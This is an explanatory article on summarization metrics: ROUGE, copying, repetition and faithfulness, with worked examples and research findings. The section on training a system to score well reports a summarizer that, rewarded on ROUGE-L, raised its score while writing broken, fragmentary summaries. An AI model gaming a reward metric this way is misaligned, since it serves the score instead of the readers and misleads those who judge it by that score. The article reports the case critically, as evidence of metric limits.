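# Automatic metrics for long-form summarization: ROUGE, copying, repetition and faithfulness

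## What an automatic summary metric compares

Automatic summarization uses computer programs to shorten a document while keeping its main points. Researchers need to know whether a new system writes better summaries than the last, but paying people to rate thousands of summaries is slow and expensive. They therefore rely mostly on automatic metrics, which are formulas or programs that give each summary a numerical score. The most common is ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases a machine's summary shares with a human-written one. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how stable such scores are, found ROUGE in 79% of recent conference papers on summarization.

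A metric can use up to three texts. The source is the document to be summarized, the reference is a person's summary of it, and the output is the system's summary. Every metric compares the output with something, and the faults its score can reflect depend on what that is.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Source | The council voted on Monday to close the old bridge during repairs. Engineers had found cracks in two of its piers. The work will take nine months and cost four million pounds. |
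| Reference | The bridge will close for nine months after engineers found cracks. |
| Output A (reworded) | Cracks have forced the town to shut its bridge until repairs are finished. |
| Output B (copied) | Engineers had found cracks in two of its piers. |
| Output C (repeating) | The bridge will close. The bridge will close. The bridge will close. |
| Output D (false) | The bridge will close for two months after engineers found cracks. |

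Output A reports the closure and its cause in new words. Output B copies a full sentence from the source but omits the closure, which is the main news. Output C states the closure three times and includes nothing else. Output D differs from the reference by one word, incorrectly stating that the work will take two months instead of nine. The word "two" appears in the source, but it refers to the number of piers.

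### The three comparisons

Comparing the output with the reference tests whether the system chose the same content as a human writer, in roughly the same words. But another human writer might have chosen different content. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked people to summarize 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had drawn on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences. In a typical article, between five and six sentences were highlighted by at least one of the five readers, but an average of only 0.63 were highlighted by three or more. Wording also varies between writers. When *References Matter* used a form of ROUGE to score human summaries of the same document against one another, the averages on three datasets fell between about 25 and 29 out of 100. A summary may therefore score low because it is bad or only because it differs from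 the reference.

Researchers compare the output with the source to detect copying and to check faithfulness, and neither needs a reference summary. To detect copying, they count the words and phrases that the output and source share. This count measures source overlap, and it would flag output B. An output is faithful if the source supports everything it states. A true statement that isn't in the source is still unfaithful, so output A would have failed the faithfulness check if it had added the river's correct name. The two checks often disagree, which can cause confusion, because a sentence copied whole is usually faithful.

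A metric can also compare the output with itself to find repetition, which is the only fault in output C. Each sentence in output C agrees with the source, so a check for false statements would not detect the problem.

### N-grams, precision and recall

Most of these comparisons count n-grams. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. One word is a unigram, two are a bigram and three are a trigram. A text of *m* words contains *m* − *n* + 1 n-grams. In the bridge example, the text is put in lower case and the punctuation removed before counting. The reference then has 11 words, 10 bigrams and 9 trigrams. The first three trigrams are "the bridge will", "bridge will close" and "will close for". N-grams can span sentence boundaries, so Output C contains the trigram "close the bridge" twice, although none of its sentences contains it.

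Once a program has counted the n-grams that two texts share, it has to divide by something, and there are two candidates. For an output and a reference:

- precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the output
- recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

Suppose an output has 10 words, the reference has 20, and they share 8. Precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. Each is easy to push up alone. A one-word output whose word occurs in the reference has perfect precision, while a system can raise recall just by writing more. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

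F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.53, a little below the ordinary average of 0.6. The gap widens as precision and recall move apart. For the one-word output, precision is 1 and recall is 0.05, which average to 0.53 but give an F1 of 0.10.

The choice of denominator matters even more when the other text is the source. A 300-word output cannot contain more than 5% of the words in a 6,000-word document, however much it copies, so dividing by the length of the source mainly measures how short the summary is. Dividing by the number of n-grams in the output is a better way to detect copying.

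### Extractive and abstractive summaries

How much copying to expect depends on the kind of system. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) defines extractive systems as those that assemble a summary exclusively from passages of the source, usually whole sentences. Abstractive systems may use words and phrases that are not in the source, as people do when they write an abstract. Output B is extractive and output A is abstractive. The two kinds overlap in practice, because abstractive systems can also copy, and many copy a great deal.

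Most tests of both kinds use one or both of two collections of news articles. One of them, CNN/DailyMail, pairs articles from the two outlets with the short bullet-point highlights published beside them, which serve as references. See and colleagues report that articles average 781 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and references average 56 in a version with about 312,000 pairs.

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset that pairs 226,711 BBC articles with their one-sentence introductions, which serve as the reference summaries. The articles are about 431 words long and the introductions about 23. About 83% of the bigrams in the introductions do not occur in the rest of the article, compared with about 54% for the CNN and DailyMail references, so a system that copies sentences does badly on XSum.

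A given amount of source overlap is thus ordinary on one dataset and conspicuous on another. The references themselves provide the natural yardstick.

### Testing a metric against human ratings

A metric is useful only if its scores agree with readers' judgments, and researchers test this by measuring the correlation between the two. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate the summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance (whether it selects the important content) and consistency (another name for faithfulness). The researchers then measured how closely each metric's ranking of the systems matched the experts' ranking.

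Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems and checks whether the metric and the raters put the two in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Four systems form six pairs. If the metric's ranking and the raters' ranking order five pairs the same way and one the opposite way, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Other common coefficients are Spearman's rho, which also compares rank orders, and Pearson's *r*, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line.

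Fabbri and colleagues included all three comparisons in their tests. These are some of their values of tau:

| Measure | Output compared with | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared single words) | References | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Share of output bigrams absent from the source | Source | −0.54 | −0.10 |
| Share of output bigrams that repeat | Itself | −0.01 | −0.46 |

Systems that used more new wording got lower ratings for faithfulness, and systems that repeated themselves got lower ratings for relevance. Repetition was almost unrelated to faithfulness. A tau of 0.41 means that the metric puts about 71% of the pairs in the raters' order, compared with 50% by chance. The 0.53 in the top row is surprising because ROUGE-1 doesn't use the source and so cannot check faithfulness directly. The most likely explanation is that systems good at one thing tended to be good at others.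 A metric's ranking may resemble the raters' ranking for reasons that have little to do with what the metric is supposed to measure.

All of these figures are system-level correlations. To get one, researchers average each system's metric scores and its human ratings separately over all the documents, then correlate the two lists of averages. A summary-level correlation uses the scores and ratings of individual summaries instead. For each document, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, correlate the scores and ratings of the different systems' summaries, then average the coefficients over the documents. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) also uses the term for comparing summaries of the same document.

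Papers use the term "summary-level" inconsistently. *CHI* (2026), which proposes a metric for unsupported statements, pools all 1,600 SummEval summaries, computes a single correlation, and also calls the result summary-level. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) uses "summary-level" only for the pooled correlation and calls the document-by-document one "sample-level". The two correlations can differ a good deal. If some articles are easy to summarize and all their summaries get high metric scores and high human ratings, the pooled correlation rises even when the metric cannot distinguish between two summaries of the same article.

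Someone choosing a model needs system-level results, as *CHI* points out, while someone who wants to catch individual bad outputs needs summary-level results. Averaging over 100 articles cancels much of the noise in the individual scores, so a metric usually looks better at ranking systems. But Bhandari and colleagues found the opposite when they tested MoverScore, which compares word meanings using numerical representations of the words, on extractive summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. Its Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.74 at the summary level and 0.05 at the system level, so it sorted the summaries of each article quite well but was useless for deciding which system was best.

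Even a fairly high system-level correlation may overstate how well a metric ranks systems. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) noted that the systems in such tests vary widely in quality, so many of the pairs are easy to order. New systems usually improve on old ones by much less. In the papers they surveyed, the average reported gain on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on a scale of 100. Over all pairs of systems, ROUGE had a tau of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on a second set of human ratings. When Deutsch and colleagues kept only the pairs within half a point of each other, tau dropped to 0.08 and 0.0. These estimates are rough because few pairs are that close, but these are exactly the comparisons for which researchers rely on the metric. The human rankings are also uncertain, since rankings recalculated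 on different random samples of about 100 documents agreed with each other only at a tau of 0.8 to 0.85.

How well a metric matches human ratings also depends on how strong the systems are. *References Matter* collected ratings for summaries by four language models from 2024 and found weak or no correlation between reference-based metrics and the ratings of individual summaries. One of the models, Claude 3.5, scored at least as high as the human-written summaries on all four qualities. When outputs are that good, distance from a reference is no longer a good measure of their quality.

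### When the source and the summary are long

Most of this evidence comes from short news articles. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022) compares the common datasets by length. In CNN/DailyMail, articles average 774 tokens and references 55, or about 7% of the article's length. In a dataset of scientific papers from the arXiv repository, the averages are 6,446 and 242 (about 4%), and in GovReport, a collection of reports by a US government agency, they are 9,409 and 607 (about 6%).

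Length affects each comparison. A long document offers more material to choose from, and Koh and colleagues argue in their survey that readers will agree even less about what belongs in the summary. A single reference then represents a smaller share of the acceptable summaries. Repetition is harder to judge in a longer summary because more pairs of sentences might duplicate each other. A summary of 4 sentences has 6 pairs to check, and one of 20 sentences has 190. Some repetition is also normal, since even a good 600-word text will use some phrases more than once.

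In long-form summarization, the comparison with the source changes most. News articles put the important content early. Kryściński and colleagues found nearly 60% of it in the first third of CNN/DailyMail articles. For longer documents, Koh, Ju and colleagues had annotators trace the sentences of reference summaries in arXiv and GovReport back to the paragraphs they came from (*How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, 2022). A program that reads only the first 1,000 tokens misses roughly 80% of that content, and one that reads 8,000 still misses about 20%. The passage that supports or contradicts a statement may be anywhere, so a faithfulness check has to search the whole document. Copying is also harder to recognize, because a 9,000-word source contains so many ordinary short phrases that even a freshly worded summary will match some by chance.

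Human ratings for long documents are scarce, so metrics are less well tested where the difficulties are greatest. Koh and colleagues had three annotators judge 204 long abstractive summaries per dataset, written by 12 systems for 17 documents. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 metrics on seven datasets, including ratings of 12 systems on 17 documents for both the arXiv dataset and GovReport. BERTScore, another metric based on numerical representations of words, had a tau of 0.52 for accuracy on the scientific papers and −0.46 on the government reports. With so few systems and documents, some of that difference may be chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that a metric that works well on one kind of document will work well on another.

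Nguyen and colleagues report a tau of 0.55 on SummEval for ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. In the original tests by Fabbri and colleagues, ROUGE-L had a tau of between 0.07 and 0.26, depending on the quality rated. Nguyen and colleagues say they focus on evaluation without references, so they probably compared each summary with its source, in which case ROUGE-L measures something closer to copying.

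## How ROUGE compares a summary with a reference, and what it misses

Chin-Yew Lin, then at the University of Southern California, introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in a 2004 paper. Most papers report the variants ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

### ROUGE-N

ROUGE-N counts shared n-grams, so ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. For each distinct n-gram *g*, the output earns credit equal to the smaller of two counts:

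credit(*g*) = min(count of *g* in the output, count of *g* in the reference)

The total credit is the number of shared n-grams in the formulas for precision and recall.

Taking the smaller count matters for an output like C, which consists of "The bridge will close" written three times. All 12 of its words occur in the reference, so a program that only checked whether each word was present would give it perfect precision. Under Lin's rule, each of the four distinct words counts once, so precision is 4/12, recall is 4/11, and F1 is 0.35.

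Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall alone. He designed it for competitions that limited summary length, so a system could not raise its score by writing more. Later systems mostly determine their own summary length, and researchers now usually report F1. If a document has several references, the program scores the output against each and uses either the highest score or the average.

### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L requires matching words to come in the same order, but they need not be next to each other. A subsequence of a text is any selection of its words in their original order. The reference contains "engineers found cracks", and so does output B if we skip the word "had". This is the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the two texts, and its length is 3.

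A program cannot simply try every selection, because a 300-word text has 2³⁰⁰ of them. It fills in a table instead. The cell L(*i*, *j*) holds the length of the LCS of the first *i* words of the output and the first *j* words of the reference, with 0 wherever either text is still empty. Two rules give every other cell:

- if word *i* of the output is the same as word *j* of the reference, L(*i*, *j*) = L(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1
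- otherwise, L(*i*, *j*) is the larger of L(*i* − 1, *j*) and L(*i*, *j* − 1)

Here is the part of the table with the first four words of output B as rows and the last three words of the reference as columns. The remaining words of each text do not occur in the other, so leaving them out does not change the result.

| | engineers | found | cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **engineers** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **had** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
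| **found** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **cracks** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The bottom right cell is the answer. For two 600-word summaries the table has 360,000 cells, which is very little work for a computer.

For precision and recall, the length of the LCS counts as the number of shared words. F1 then simplifies to

ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × LCS ÷ (words in the output + words in the reference)

For output B this is 2 × 3 ÷ (9 + 11), or 0.30. The four outputs from the bridge example score as follows:

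| Output | Words | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reworded) | 13 | the bridge | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| B (copied) | 9 | engineers found cracks | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| C (repeating) | 12 | the bridge will close | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| D (false) | 11 | everything except "two" | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Output A is accurate and gives both the closure and its cause, but it ranks last on all three scores. It gets no credit for "shut" because the reference uses "close". Both texts contain "cracks", but the word comes first in output A and last in the reference, so it cannot be in the same common subsequence as "the bridge".

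Output D scores highest, although it gets the length of the closure wrong. That mistake loses it one matching word out of 11. An output that kept "nine months" but changed "found" to "discovered" would lose as much, so the score is the same for a false statement and a harmless synonym. A single mismatch lowers the score less in a longer summary. If a 300-word output matched its reference in everything but one number, its ROUGE-L would be 0.997.

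### Summaries of several sentences

Lin also defined a version of ROUGE-L for summaries of more than one sentence, which some software calls ROUGE-Lsum. For each reference sentence, it finds the LCS with every output sentence and counts the words of the reference sentence that belong to at least one of these subsequences. The total over all reference sentences replaces the LCS length in the formula.

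Suppose an output reads "Engineers found cracks. The bridge will close for nine months." All 10 of its words are in the reference, but the two parts come in the opposite order. If the program treats the output as one sequence, the LCS is "the bridge will close for nine months", and ROUGE-L is 2 × 7 ÷ 21, or 0.67. In the sentence-by-sentence version, the first sentence matches three words of the reference and the second matches seven more, so the score is 2 × 10 ÷ 21, or 0.95.

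The two versions of ROUGE-L can differ much more on a 20-sentence summary, whose sentences could come in many reasonable orders. The sentence-by-sentence version does not penalize a sensible reordering. It is also more lenient, because each reference sentence can match stray words anywhere in the output. Many papers write only "ROUGE-L" for either version.

### The first tests against human judges

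Lin tested ROUGE on data from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) of 2001 to 2003, a series of competitions in summarizing news. Human judges had estimated how much of the content of a human-written summary each system's summary covered. For single-article summaries of about 100 words, ROUGE-L scores correlated closely with the judges' scores across about a dozen systems, with a Pearson correlation of 0.83 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data.

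Lin also tested ROUGE on headlines of about 10 words and on 10- to 400-word summaries of sets of articles. Correlations in the high 0.90s were hard to reach on the sets of articles. Leaving out very common words such as "the" usually helped, and so did using more references. Fabbri and colleagues report that Lin still concluded, in related work on the DUC tasks, that a single reference was enough for the metric to be effective.

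These results are the original evidence for ROUGE, but they are weak evidence for using it on long-form summarization. Even the 400-word summaries condensed groups of news articles, not one long document. The judges also assessed how much of a particular reference each summary covered, which is very close to what ROUGE approximates but different from whether a summary is clear, accurate or useful.

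### Agreement with readers in SummEval

For SummEval, the collection of expert ratings for 16 news summarization systems, Fabbri and colleagues scored every output against 11 references, the original one and ten that other people had written. Most datasets have only one, so ROUGE had an unusually good chance to do well. These are the system-level values of Kendall's tau for three of the qualities that the experts rated:

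| | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-4 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

ROUGE-L is the weakest in every column. Excluding ties, it ranked about 62% of system pairs in the same order as the experts for relevance and about 54% for coherence, which is barely better than chance. The coherence result is not very surprising, because coherence depends mainly on how each sentence follows from the one before. ROUGE-L depends on word order, but an LCS contains almost no information about how sentences connect.

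Tau and Pearson's *r* are different coefficients, so 0.24 can't be compared directly with Lin's 0.99, but the drop is still large. Better summarization systems are one likely reason. Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Maxime Peyrard that the standard metrics agreed with one another on the weaker summaries from the early competitions but disagreed on stronger ones.

ROUGE is also limited by the quality of the references. In SummEval, experts also rated the original CNN/DailyMail references, giving them 3.26 out of 5 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. The first three sentences of the article, a standard baseline called Lead-3, got 4.16 and 4.14. Many of the references are bullet points strung together, and some include links or teasers for other articles. *References Matter* scored these original references as if a system had written them, using the ten newer references as the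 standard. They did worse than nearly every system on measures of shared n-grams. A high ROUGE score on this dataset therefore means that a summary resembles references that experts did not rate highly.

### A different reference, a different ranking

Suppose another writer had summarized the bridge story as "Cracks have shut the old bridge until repairs are finished." Against this reference, the same four outputs rank differently. Output A rises from last place, with a ROUGE-L of 0.17, to first, with 0.70. The false output D drops from 0.91 to 0.19, and outputs B and C get 0.11 and 0.18.

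Averaging over many articles reduces some of this instability, and *References Matter* measured how much is left. The study ranked 20 systems, 16 from SummEval and four language models from 2024, by their average score against one randomly chosen human reference per article. It repeated this 100 times and compared the rankings. For ROUGE-1, the average tau between two rankings was 0.51, which means that switching between two equally reasonable sets of references reversed the order of roughly a quarter of the pairs of systems. ROUGE-L was somewhat steadier, at 0.62. Some pairs of rankings were almost unrelated.

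Metrics that go beyond exact wording did better. METEOR, which also matches synonyms and words with the same stem, reached 0.76. BERTScore reached 0.79, and BLEURT, a language model trained on human ratings, reached 0.86. When only the best score over several references counted, ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to become as stable as BERTScore was with one.

In SummEval, the ROUGE-1 scores of different people's summaries of one article varied by about 35 points out of 100 on average. The four language models' average ROUGE-L scores, with all the references in use, lay between 31.6 and 32.8. With such small gaps between models, a different choice of reference can easily change their order. Rankings were much more stable on news data from the 2004 DUC competition, where tau was above 0.9 for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. But there were only four systems to rank, and the summaries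 had at most 75 characters. *References Matter* suggests that the high tau may be due to the short length.

Adding references helps only if it brings ROUGE scores closer to readers' judgments, as it did on SummEval. *References Matter* reports newer ratings, by three graduate students in computational linguistics, of summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres. These ratings agreed only weakly with ROUGE, and the agreement stayed about the same or fell slightly as the study added references.

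### No fixed top of the scale

Most papers report ROUGE on a scale from 0 to 100, but summaries usually can't reach 100, even when a human wrote them. When scores are averaged over the two bridge references, an output identical to the first reference scores 1.00 against it and 0.19 against the second. The average is 0.60, or 60 out of 100.

In *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, Schluter (2017) scored human summaries against each other, using 30 sets of news articles from DUC 2004 with four references each. On average, one person's summary scored 39.92 for ROUGE-1 and 9.39 for ROUGE-2 against the other three. In one set, a single reference used about 60 different word stems and the four together used about 160. Most of those stems appeared a different number of times in different references, so 136 of the 160 could earn only partial credit.

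One could instead find the highest ROUGE score that any selection of source sentences can get. Schluter proved that finding the best selection is NP-hard, so no known method is both fast and certain to find it in every case. In practice, repeatedly adding the sentence with the highest score for its length did about as well as an exact search.

These ceilings depend heavily on the dataset. The best possible ROUGE-1 for an extractive system was around 50 for news summaries of about 100 words, 64 for the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles (with a limit of 335 words), and 84 for summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights (with a limit of 805 words). A score of 50 is therefore close to the ceiling on the news data and far below it on the court judgments. Schluter used recall, which tends to rise as summaries get longer. Scores from different datasets are not directly comparable,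 particularly when the summaries differ in length.

### What length does to the score

F1 reduces the advantage of writing more but does not remove it. Suppose an output has a ROUGE-L of *F* and the system adds another passage. From the formula above, the score goes up whenever

words added to the LCS ÷ words added to the output > *F* ÷ 2

At a ROUGE-L of 0.30, adding a passage to a summary raises the score if more than 15% of the passage's words extend the longest common subsequence (LCS) with the reference. For example, a 200-word summary and a 400-word reference with an LCS of 90 words give a score of 0.30. Adding 100 words to the summary that lengthen the LCS by 20 raises the score to 0.31, even though 80 of the new words add nothing to the LCS.

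Common words alone can raise the ROUGE-L score of unrelated texts. If two unrelated 600-word texts each use "the" 36 times, their longest common subsequence (LCS) has at least 36 words, which gives a score of at least 0.06. This effect doesn't shrink as texts get longer. If an output and an unrelated reference are each cut in half, the LCS of the first halves followed by the LCS of the second halves is a common subsequence of the full texts. The full LCS is therefore at least as long as the two combined, and often longer. If the writing is similar throughout, doubling the length of both texts at least doubles the average number of matching words and exactly doubles the denominator, so the score for irrelevant text stays level or rises slightly.

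Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested ROUGE-L on data from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people answer questions in a paragraph or more. A public leaderboard ranked systems partly by ROUGE-L against those answers. The researchers submitted two deliberately useless methods. One picked a random human answer to a different question, and the other copied the question five times. They also scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers.

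| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG, an existing system | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, an existing system | 18.5 |
| The researchers' own system | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |

Copying the question scored higher than both existing systems on this set of questions, but slightly lower than the better one on the leaderboard's hidden test set. The researchers' own system scored three points higher than the human answers. Volunteers comparing the two side by side preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time.

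The system built by Krishna and colleagues wrote answers averaging 187 words. When the researchers shortened them, its ROUGE-L score fell to as low as 17.4, so length accounted for much of its lead. Lengthening an answer by repeating its text barely raised the score, which fits the formula, since repeated text seldom extends the longest common subsequence.

Krishna and colleagues expected ROUGE-L to be less reliable for answers to open questions than for summaries, because such answers can go in many directions while a summary has to stay close to its source. But length affects the scores of summaries too. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) tested a common baseline that summarizes a sentence by keeping its first few words. Keeping about 18 words instead of the usual 8 raised ROUGE-1 F1 by 4.2 points, even though the method chose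 words in the same way. The study recommends reporting average output length and comparing only systems with outputs of similar length.

F1 can also hide differences in length. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compared systems on CNN/DailyMail and found two with very similar ROUGE-1 scores, although one's summaries were about 40% longer than the other's. All the systems wrote longer summaries than the references. Length matters to a reader who wants a short summary, and the paper argues for treating it as a separate aspect of quality.

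### Training a system to score well

In 2017, developers normally trained summarizers to predict each next word of the reference. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, added reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, and used the summary's ROUGE-L score as the reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by always choosing the most probable next word and another by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. Training made the words of the random summary more likely in future if it had the higher ROUGE-L score, and less likely if it had the lower one.

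The researchers then asked raters to score the summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores had the worst ratings for both qualities. Its summaries tended to end in fragments. One summary about a motor race ended in pieces such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and then single words separated by full stops. It had a ROUGE-1 of 50, while the other two models' more readable summaries had 42 and 44. Rewarding ROUGE-2 instead produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

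Combining the two kinds of training worked better than either alone, so the ROUGE reward helped as long as something else kept the sentences intact. The paper's abstract gives the 41.16 as its main result and then says that people preferred the new model's summaries, but those two findings belong to different models.

These systems are far out of date, and current language models rarely write broken sentences. The experiment still matters because it separated the score from the quality it was supposed to measure. Even a high correlation between ROUGE and human ratings comes from systems whose developers were mostly trying to produce good summaries, and it may not hold for a system that has learned to raise the score by other means.

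### Missing settings and faulty software

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) found that papers often compute ROUGE differently, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. It checked 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE scores. Only 5% listed the settings they had used, and 35% named the software. Grusky counted a result as reproducible if the paper named its software and settings, named software that has no settings, or linked to code with the complete evaluation. Only 20% of the papers met any of these conditions.

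Grusky tested how much the settings matter by repeatedly scoring the same Lead-3 baseline summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, changing one setting at a time. The starting point was F1 from Lin's original program with its default settings.

| Change | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce words to their stems before matching | +1.68 | +0.54 | +1.31 |
| Ignore very common words | −2.21 | −0.58 | −0.99 |
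| Do not split summaries into sentences | none | none | −11.17 |
| Split sentences at every full stop | none | none | −3.44 |
| Report recall in place of F1 | +10.88 | +5.00 | +9.92 |
| *Average gap between the top five systems* | *0.50* | *0.18* | *0.53* |

Stemming, which lets "closed" match "close", changes ROUGE-1 by more than three times the average gap between the leading systems, and Grusky suspects that about half of all published scores include it. Sentence splitting has the largest effect on ROUGE-L. Without it, the program treats each text as one long sequence, which made the difference in the reordered bridge summary. These numbers come from one baseline and one set of short news summaries. The effect of sentence splitting could well be larger for summaries of several hundred words, because they have more sentences that might come in a different order.

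Software errors add to the confusion. Grusky compared 17 unofficial ROUGE packages with Lin's program on about 13,000 summaries and found scoring errors in all but one. Of the papers that named their software, 76% had used a package with errors. If the papers that didn't name their software used faulty packages at the same rate, more than 2,000 papers are affected.

One package from Microsoft, popular for evaluating image captions, computes

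F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (recall + β² × precision)

with β = 1.2 in place of 1, which gives recall more weight. Its programmers had apparently confused two settings of Lin's program. Another package introduced stemming in late 2019 and turned it on by default in 2020, so the same command now produces different scores for the same summaries.

Some discrepancies are less serious than the totals suggest. Grusky reports how often each package's scores differ from those of Lin's program, but not by how much. In a widely used package from Google, 97% of ROUGE-L scores differ, mainly because the package defaults to the single-sequence version. With the sentence-by-sentence version selected and stemming off, all its scores match. The package works well enough for someone who knows which version they want and reports it. But a comparison can mislead when a paper sets its own score against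 one copied from an earlier paper that used a different version.

As a demonstration, Grusky scored the Lead-3 baseline with a popular but faulty ROUGE package and unusual settings, and presented the result as a new system called Rogue-3. Its ROUGE-1 score was 73.89, while the best published system in the comparison had 47.78. With Lin's program, the same sentences scored 40.34.

### The case for ROUGE

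Despite these faults, ROUGE is still the usual choice. *References Matter* found it in 79% of summarization papers at three major conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found BERTScore, the next most common metric, in 44%. The study attributes ROUGE's popularity to its simplicity, low computing requirements, reproducibility and the ease of adapting it to other languages.

ROUGE can score thousands of summaries on an ordinary laptop, and anyone can check a result by hand. If a score looks odd, it is easy to find the words responsible, which is rarely possible when a language model produces the score. With the same texts, program and settings, ROUGE should give the same result ten years later, whereas a commercial language model may no longer exist by then. ROUGE can still help distinguish systems that differ greatly in quality.

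ROUGE needs no training data, so researchers can use it on any language that a program can split into words, including languages with no human ratings to train a better metric on. But stemming and lists of common words depend on the language, and Grusky notes that no standard program exists for languages other than English.

Researchers also use ROUGE partly out of habit. *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, a blog post by Reiter, a specialist in computer-generated text, cites a survey of the main language-processing conferences of 2021. Every paper that introduced a new summarization model used ROUGE, and 69% used nothing else. Researchers told Reiter that a new model with poor ROUGE scores was almost impossible to publish, whatever other evidence supported it. Reiter knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in practice.

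Other metrics are just as easy to compute as ROUGE. Reiter describes a study that measured how long doctors took to correct computer-written notes of their consultations with patients, and compared those times with a range of metrics, including seven versions of ROUGE. The best predictor was edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the reference. Its correlation with correction time was 0.55, below the 0.7 that Reiter considers the minimum for a useful metric.

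## Measuring how much a summary copies from its source

A ROUGE score does not show whether a system condensed a document or copied a few well-chosen sentences from it. Researchers measure copying with several formulas, and two that sound almost the same can give 100% and 6% for the same summary.

### The share of n-grams found in the source

The simplest measure is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the source:

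copied share = output n-grams that occur in the source ÷ all n-grams in the output

The remaining n-grams are novel. Many papers report the novel share, which is 1 minus the copied share, as a measure of how abstractive a summary is. These are the copied shares in the bridge example, with the human reference added for comparison:

| Text | Single words | Bigrams | Trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reworded) | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
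| B (copied) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C (repeating) | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| D (false) | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Reference | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

All seven trigrams in output B occur in the source. No other text in the table shares a trigram with the source, although every word of output C and most words of output D come from it. Shared single words mainly show that two texts have the same subject.

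The copied share generally falls as *n* grows, because a trigram can occur in the source only if both of its bigrams do. Trigrams are a reasonable compromise between bigrams, which match many ordinary phrases such as "of the", and longer n-grams, which miss a copied sentence as soon as a few of its words change.

Programs also differ in how they count repeated words. Some follow ROUGE and count an n-gram as copied at most as many times as it occurs in the source. The source contains "the" three times but "bridge", "will" and "close" once each, so under that rule only 6 of output C's 12 words count as copied. The other 6 count as new, although they all appear in the source. For detecting copying, it makes more sense to count every occurrence, since the repeats are copied too.

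A stricter version also requires the shared phrases to come in the same order. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) finds the longest common subsequence of bigrams in the summary and the source, and divides its length by the number of bigrams in the summary. On Reddit posts, GPT models not trained to summarize scored between 61% and 76%. Models trained on human-written summaries of such posts scored 48% or 49%.

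### Dividing by the source's n-grams instead

Some researchers divide the shared n-grams by the number in the source. Suppose the output has M trigrams and the source has N. If each copied trigram in the output counts once, then

shared trigrams ÷ N = copied share × M ÷ N

The copied share is at most 1, so this score cannot exceed M/N. Output B, which is copied entirely from the source, scores 7/30, or about 0.23. At the average summary and source lengths in GovReport, the collection of government reports, a fully copied summary would score about 0.06.

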